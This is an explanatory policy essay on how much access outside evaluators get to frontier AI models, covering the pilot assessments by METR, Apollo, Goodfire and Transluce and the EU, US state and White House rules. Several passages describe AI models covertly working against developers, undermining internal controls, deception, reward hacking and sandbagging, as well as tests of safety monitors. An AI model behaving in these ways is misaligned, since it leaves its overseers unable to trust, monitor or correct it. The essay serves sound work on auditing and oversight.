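Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. This could matter a great deal if the strongest evidence for a conclusion were also commercially sensitive. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it cannot share publicly.

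EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Repeatability is difficult here because, if only six people can see the evidence, no other researcher can check their work in the ordinary way. More than one evaluator at each company would help. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

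Outside evaluators have already published uncomfortable findings about Anthropic. In early November, METR assessed how far AI was accelerating the company's own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the report prompted concern about how close the leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. A company with complete control over publication would have had reason to soften the report, though one report does not prove that METR could publish anything it found.

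### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, "cool off" periods and publication. They combine the audit paper's secure room with contractual rules like those in finance. But the four assessments are quite different.

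Apollo Research set out to examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of Apollo's access in the first stage: selected public and unreleased models, versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who could explain them. Apollo planned one report on the incentives in training and another on tests, internal use, and detection.

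OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence, but cannot request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the agreement.

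METR planned to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors had missed. It would set its own priorities within that run, sample from saved versions of the model, and read training and monitoring records. The two sides had also provisionally agreed to a further assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors.

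Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Cathy O'Neil's objection to auditors who also sell repairs applies here. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an independent audit.

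**Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, has published the most detailed access terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety arguments. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

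Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. Disagreements go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. This process resembles the adjudication Casper and colleagues called for, and gives evaluators part of the board contact demanded in the open letter. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it is a less neutral judge than a regulator or court.

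The largest restriction is on publication. Transluce controls the text of its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will receive the full version, but the public will learn nothing from this pilot about the kind of model that did much of the hacking in July, even if Transluce tests one.

### Promised and actual access

The table compares the arrangements using the audit paper's access levels. Those levels predate the practice of hiding a model's written reasoning from users. The table classes raw reasoning as grey-box access because the public cannot see it.

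| Arrangement | Access to the model | Outside-the-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access, as pledged in September | Anything from black-box to white-box, depending on the employee | Broad, including internal messages and colleagues |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team |
| Apollo at OpenAI, as announced | Selected models and saved versions, with tools for testing: at least black-box | Selected training data, test results and monitoring records; approved employees |
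| Apollo at OpenAI, as Apollo described it in December | One model | One part of that model's training |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples from saved versions in one training run: at least black-box | Training, test and monitoring records for that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of internals: de facto white-box or more | Enough to monitor and debug training |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and their raw reasoning: grey-box | Selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

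Of OpenAI's four announced assessments, only Goodfire's is clearly built around white-box analysis. The others mostly gain outside-the-box access, and the complaints about them mainly concern people, records and scope. Much of Casper and colleagues' discussion of security is about stopping auditors from copying the weights. The on-site devices solve much of that problem, and the debate is now about what else the evaluators may see.

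### Critics of the OpenAI pilots

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

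That is the best argument against the restrictions. An evaluator can request a document only if it knows or suspects the document exists. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, an outsider would have been much more likely to hear about the agents' message board in conversation than to ask for the right record. A worried employee is also less likely to speak if the company will find out about the conversation.

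Some limits have a reasonable purpose. Internal messages contain personal information and secrets unrelated to safety, and no transfer limit can stop an evaluator from remembering them. The rule on confirming employees' remarks may prevent errors, since one person's account of a training run can be wrong. According to NPR, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

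None of this makes the access employee-like, and Transluce says its own access is "not comparable". Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but he sees a retreat from Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement said the pilots met its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge. A pilot can reasonably start small, but Casper and colleagues warned in 2024, when black-box audits were the norm, that early practices tend to persist and later get written into regulation.

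### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI took the assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking. Faisal (2026) reports both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

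The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Chen refers to initial access and OpenAI had always described Apollo's work as having two stages. But in its November announcement, OpenAI promised multiple models and saved versions, along with monitoring systems, for the first stage. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced even for that stage, though the word "selected" in the announcement gave it room to decide how much to provide.

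METR's assessment also has a narrow scope, concentrating on a single training run, but it can support a conclusion about that run. Apollo had much broader claims to test, including whether models had tried to undermine OpenAI's controls during internal use. Records from one part of one model's training could at most show whether that part encouraged such behaviour, not whether it happened during internal use. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment", and on Meinke's account of the facts this is correct.

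Apollo had an interest in presenting the offer as inadequate because it was still negotiating for more. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said earlier that the terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, and had called the project a pilot "towards" one. In December, it complained that even this limited arrangement had shrunk.

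The talks were continuing as of 5 December. Apollo could complain publicly partly because it had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. The contract terms OpenAI published a year earlier treated the agreement itself as confidential, so an evaluator bound by them could have breached its contract by revealing how little it was allowed to see.

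## How the arguments reached laws and standards

When a company lets evaluators in voluntarily, it decides what they can see, but a law can set that access instead. Casper and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments were already calling for AI audits, often without specifying how much access auditors should get. By late 2026, European rules mentioned weights, activations and gradients, while most American rules still didn't specify the level of access.

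The evidence that lawmakers came to agree with the two MIT-led papers is stronger than the evidence that the papers influenced them. The clearest evidence of influence would be a submission that officials acted on or a citation in an official document. The known submissions and citations mostly involve the papers' own authors, and the strongest rules are consistent with the audit paper but don't cite it.

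### The comment to NIST

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* appeared alongside a comment its authors submitted to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards in the United States. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had told NIST to develop guidelines for evaluating harmful AI capabilities, and NIST had asked the public for advice. The comment addressed policy questions about white-box and outside-the-box audits.

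The comment to NIST is the most direct contact between either paper and a government, but it shows only that officials received the argument. NIST had requested comments under President Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, a year after the comment.

### Google and the source code

In 2021, Google claimed that input/output auditing would always be better than access to source code. It was arguing against a provision in the European Commission's draft AI Act that would have let national authorities see the source code of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, when they needed it to check compliance.

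Google had a point about source code, narrowly defined. A neural network's code mostly specifies the arithmetic, while what the model has learned is in its weights. Someone who read all of a chatbot's code would not find out whether it flatters its users, and would learn more by asking it a few hundred well-chosen questions. But this is a reason to ask for the weights as well as the code, not to limit auditors to queries.

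The final Act kept access to source code but, for high-risk systems, required authorities to find first that tests and documents are not enough. This partly accepts Google's view that tests and documents should come first, but rejects the idea that source code access is never needed. Industry groups continued to oppose the provision. In June 2025, when the EU was considering how to simplify the Act, the European trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) and its German counterpart Bitkom (2025) both listed source code access among the provisions to remove.

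Google also recommended performance tests in a later lobbying paper, but as a way to decide which models to regulate. It argued that tests were better for this purpose than thresholds for computing power, training data or number of users (Google, 2023). This argument does not address what auditors may see.

### Who cited the papers

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 30 countries, cited both MIT-led papers in January 2025. It is the most prominent official document to do so. However, Casper was one of its writers, so the citations are weak evidence that the papers had convinced anyone new.

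The evaluator Apollo Research cited the audit paper in 2026 when it argued for working inside AI companies, but Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote that paper. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the European Commission that evaluators need access to model weights. Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the audit paper, co-founded the institute. Its submission, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), cited a newer paper that Casper had co-written.

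Researchers who want to change policy are expected to write to officials and work on official reports, and doing so doesn't make the argument wrong. But a count of citations would overstate how far the idea had spread on its own.

Uuk also used evidence from METR that was independent of the audit paper. In 2025, after testing OpenAI's o3, METR warned that its methods were "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. This supports the argument better than another citation would, because an evaluator with only partial access had encountered the problem the paper describes.

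The RLHF paper has had much less visible influence on policy. Its disclosure list has no clear counterpart in any of the rules discussed below, possibly in part because lawmakers usually regulate risks rather than training methods. That choice has had one advantage, because a 2023 law about human raters would have missed much of the automated grading that developers now use.

### Later policy papers from MIT

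Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote both papers, responded to a more general objection to regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Many companies and some researchers say that governments should wait for strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI. The three reply that companies hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for it may never get it. They conclude that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence. They list 15 policies that would help, including independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do more.

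They also compare today's calls for evidence with the tactics of the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985. The comparison shows that companies can use such calls to delay regulation, but not that everyone who makes them is doing so. The evidence about smoking was also already strong by 1965, while many of the feared harms from AI have not happened. The argument about missing evidence is better because it does not depend on anyone's motives. A mistaken rule that makes companies report incidents would also do less harm than a mistaken ban on a product, so a reporting rule needs less evidence to justify it.

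Shayne Longpre, also at MIT, led work on outsiders who test AI systems uninvited. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues observed that companies' terms of service often forbid what safety tests require, such as trying to get harmful answers. Researchers who do this in good faith could lose their accounts or be sued. The team asked companies to promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts.

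*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), from a larger group that Longpre also led, dealt with what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to send reports to every company affected. Sharing reports matters because a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's model.

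These proposals complement the case for white-box audits. Even if a law gave a few approved auditors full access, thousands of other people would still have only black-box access, and some of them would find failures that the auditors had missed. Protecting those people places very little burden on companies. The main risk is that someone could pass off an attack as research, so both papers attach conditions to the protection.

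### What the EU's Code of Practice promises

The European Commission (2025) published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can use to show they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and the experts who led its drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the chapter promise to have independent outsiders evaluate a new model for the most serious risks, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators should get, "as appropriate":

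- the model's activations, gradients and raw outputs, such as the probabilities of output words
- its written reasoning
- the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant training data, test sets and earlier results
- enough time, for which the chapter suggests at least 20 business days in most cases

The list closely matches the audit paper's grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access. It does not include the weights, but an evaluator can do most white-box work without a copy of them. The chapter also describes fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities and test its safeguards. Companies need permission to store or analyse what evaluators type or what the model answers, which makes it harder for them to prepare the model for the next test.

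There is no proof that any of this came from the audit paper. The chapter doesn't cite research, and any specialist asked to list a model's internals would mention activations and gradients. A personal connection is possible, since Bengio chaired both the *International AI Safety Report* and one of the groups that drafted the Code.

The overlap with Longpre's work is more distinctive. The Code's measure on monitoring models after release says that companies will not retaliate against independent evaluators by "legal or technical" means if the evaluators follow certain rules. The 2024 paper proposed the same two kinds of protection. The measure also says that a company cannot normally delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Again, the Code names no source.

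The promises have gaps, starting with the phrase "as appropriate", which lets a company argue that queries are enough. A company can also skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The public may see little of the results, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

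Google signed the Code of Practice, although according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*, it still feared that the AI Act and the Code would slow down AI in Europe.

### The Commission's power to look inside

The EU AI Act's Article 92, which took effect on 2 August 2026, lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power to check compliance when the documents a company has supplied are not enough, or to investigate serious risks that could affect the whole EU. The article covers access through an ordinary programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

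The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains what those words can cover. The Commission may ask for the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. A company that refuses can face a fine, which PPC Land says can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

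This power goes further than the September 2026 pledges of "employee-like access" by Anthropic and OpenAI, and it came earlier, since the March 2026 draft already included employee-level access. It also comes closer than the other rules to what the audit paper recommended. But the Commission doesn't have to use it, so a company could release several models without any official ever looking inside one.

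Industry groups and campaigners both tried to change the draft. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, called the access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". BSA, a software industry group, complained that the draft didn't tie the access to the purpose of an evaluation. Uuk supported the powers and asked for more. The table compares some of their requests with the regulation the Commission adopted in July.

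| Issue | Request | Final regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The same access as employees | BSA: remove it | Keeps it as an option |
| Limits on access | BSA: tie access to the purpose of the evaluation | Access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
| Company logs of what evaluators do | BSA: objected to letting the Commission have them disabled and removed | The Commission can have them disabled, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require |
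| Experts' conflicts of interest | Uuk: require public declarations covering three years | Experts must declare their interests |
| Versions without safeguards | Uuk: name them explicitly | Does not name them |
| Results | Uuk: require the Commission to publish summaries | The chapter on evaluations does not require it |

Both sides got part of what they wanted. Judging by the timing, their comments may have influenced the changes, but the Commission could have made the same changes for its own reasons. Uuk's submission was not the reason the regulation mentions weights, since the draft already mentioned them.

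BSA's point about logs is the best security objection. Without logs, a company could not check whether an evaluator had used its weights only for the evaluation, and it would be harder to find out who was responsible for a leak. But the company could also use the logs to see every test and prepare its next model to pass. A third party could keep the logs sealed and open them only if a leak was suspected. The regulation's article on access does not mention this option.

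Secrecy about the results is harder to defend. A company can fairly protect its trade secrets, but a short summary could leave those out. If the Commission publishes nothing, the public will not know whether it examined a model thoroughly, briefly or not at all. Such secrecy conflicts with the audit paper's other main conclusion, that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used.

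### State laws in the US

American states have focused on making companies publish their plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors. The report that accompanies a new model must state how far outsiders were involved, but a company can comply by reporting that none were. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

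New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents, but within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. It does not require them to hire an auditor.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the law also sets rules on access, record-keeping and the publication of results. The coalition, which advised on the bill's wording, compares the auditors to accountants and describes their job as verifying safety protocols and legal compliance. Such an audit mainly requires a company's records, so it could be thorough without examining the model's internals, such as its gradients.

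Other states are working on who may be an auditor. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. In California, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The ban's effect will depend on how broadly officials interpret "audit". If they applied it to unpaid academics who test a chatbot and publish their findings, the ban would restrict the people Longpre's papers were meant to protect.

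### Federal policy and the White House Accord

According to PPC Land, Trump signed an order in June 2026 that revived the idea of government review before a powerful model is released, 17 months after he had abolished Biden's version. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but after objections from industry the signed order allowed 30. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the signed order.

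The shorter period of 30 calendar days has about 21 working days, barely more than the EU Code's suggested minimum for a typical evaluation. That may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves reviewers little time to design new ones or follow up a strange result.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

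The Accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the six companies then agreed to:

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
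| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

A company meets the auditor deadline by hiring an auditor, who then has no deadline for finishing the audit. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the company must hire the auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards to audit. This could be useful if auditors help decide what the standards should cover, but they would later be judging their own advice.

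In an opinion piece in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) points out that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but the criticism is correct. For example, OpenAI counts all its pilots with outside assessors towards the Accord, even though the pilots differ.

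### Plans, compliance and the model itself

These rules differ in an important way that is easy to miss when they are all described as "audits". Suppose a company's safety framework says that it will ask each new model 100 questions about biological weapons and release the model only if it answers fewer than 10. A law that requires publication lets outsiders read and criticise the plan. A compliance audit checks whether the company asked the 100 questions and counted the answers correctly. An examination of the model might find that a little fine-tuning, or an unusual prompt, makes it answer 90. The model would then be dangerous even though the company had published its plan and followed it.

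Compliance audits are still useful because they can catch a company that skips its own tests, which examining the finished model would not reveal. But their value depends on the quality of the plan they check against, and the company writes that plan in most of these regulatory systems.

| Rule | What it mainly checks | Outside evaluation | Access to the model | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
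| EU AI Act, Article 92, with the 2026 regulation | The model and legal compliance | The Commission or its experts may evaluate | Can include weights, source code and whatever employees can use | Chapter on evaluations requires none |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The plan and the model | Promised for new models, with exceptions | Activations, gradients and a version with few safeguards, "as appropriate" | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
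| California SB 53 | The plan | Optional, but companies must say how far they used it | None required | Framework, and a report for each new model |
| New York RAISE Act | The plan | No audit required | None required | Framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | The plan and compliance | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Rules on access accompany the audit, which centres on compliance | Framework and model reports; rules on publishing audit results |
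| White House Accord (voluntary) | Internal controls | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Deadlines name no level | Deadlines require none |

Only the European rules clearly provide for outsiders to study a model's internals. The Code makes this a normal part of releasing an advanced model, but it depends on companies' promises. Under Article 92, which has legal force, the Commission decides whether such a study takes place. A company that operates in both the EU and Illinois might therefore have its model examined in depth by European regulators, while Illinois would check only its paperwork.

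### The cost of depth and the risk of early standards

Few people have the skills to carry out deep evaluations. A team that spends 20 business days on each model can examine about 12 models a year, so fifteen companies with two major models each would need three teams. But the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ basic calculations belongs in the strictest category, and the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warn that hundreds of models may soon pass that threshold. Examining 200 models a year would take 17 teams. The number of models covered therefore affects the number of evaluators needed at least as much as the depth of each examination does. The same experts want the Commission to limit the strictest duties to the most capable models.

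They also recommended expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and paying technical staff much more than usual. Because qualified candidates are scarce, Uuk would let people move straight from AI companies into evaluating models until August 2028, with stricter rules afterwards. That would be a real loss of independence. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, restricts experts who have worked for the drug industry within the past three years.

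Another objection is that lawmakers could require specific methods before anyone knows which ones work. This concern is serious because fine-tuning tests, a widely used biology test and tools that read activations have all since given misleading results in some cases. If a law had required any of these in 2024, companies would now have to produce doubtful results.

Evaluation methods can fail within months, which is a good argument against writing particular tests into law, but not against a right of access. The EU Code mostly avoids the problem by calling for methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" and by listing kinds of access that evaluators can use for whatever tests they trust. The experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, which may be too slow.

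If early practices persist, as Casper and colleagues warned, whatever companies do while methods mature is likely to become the standard. Supporters of waiting tend to leave out this drawback. Illinois will face it in 2028, when its first auditors will probably borrow their methods from the assessments that companies are now arranging for themselves, under terms the companies helped write.
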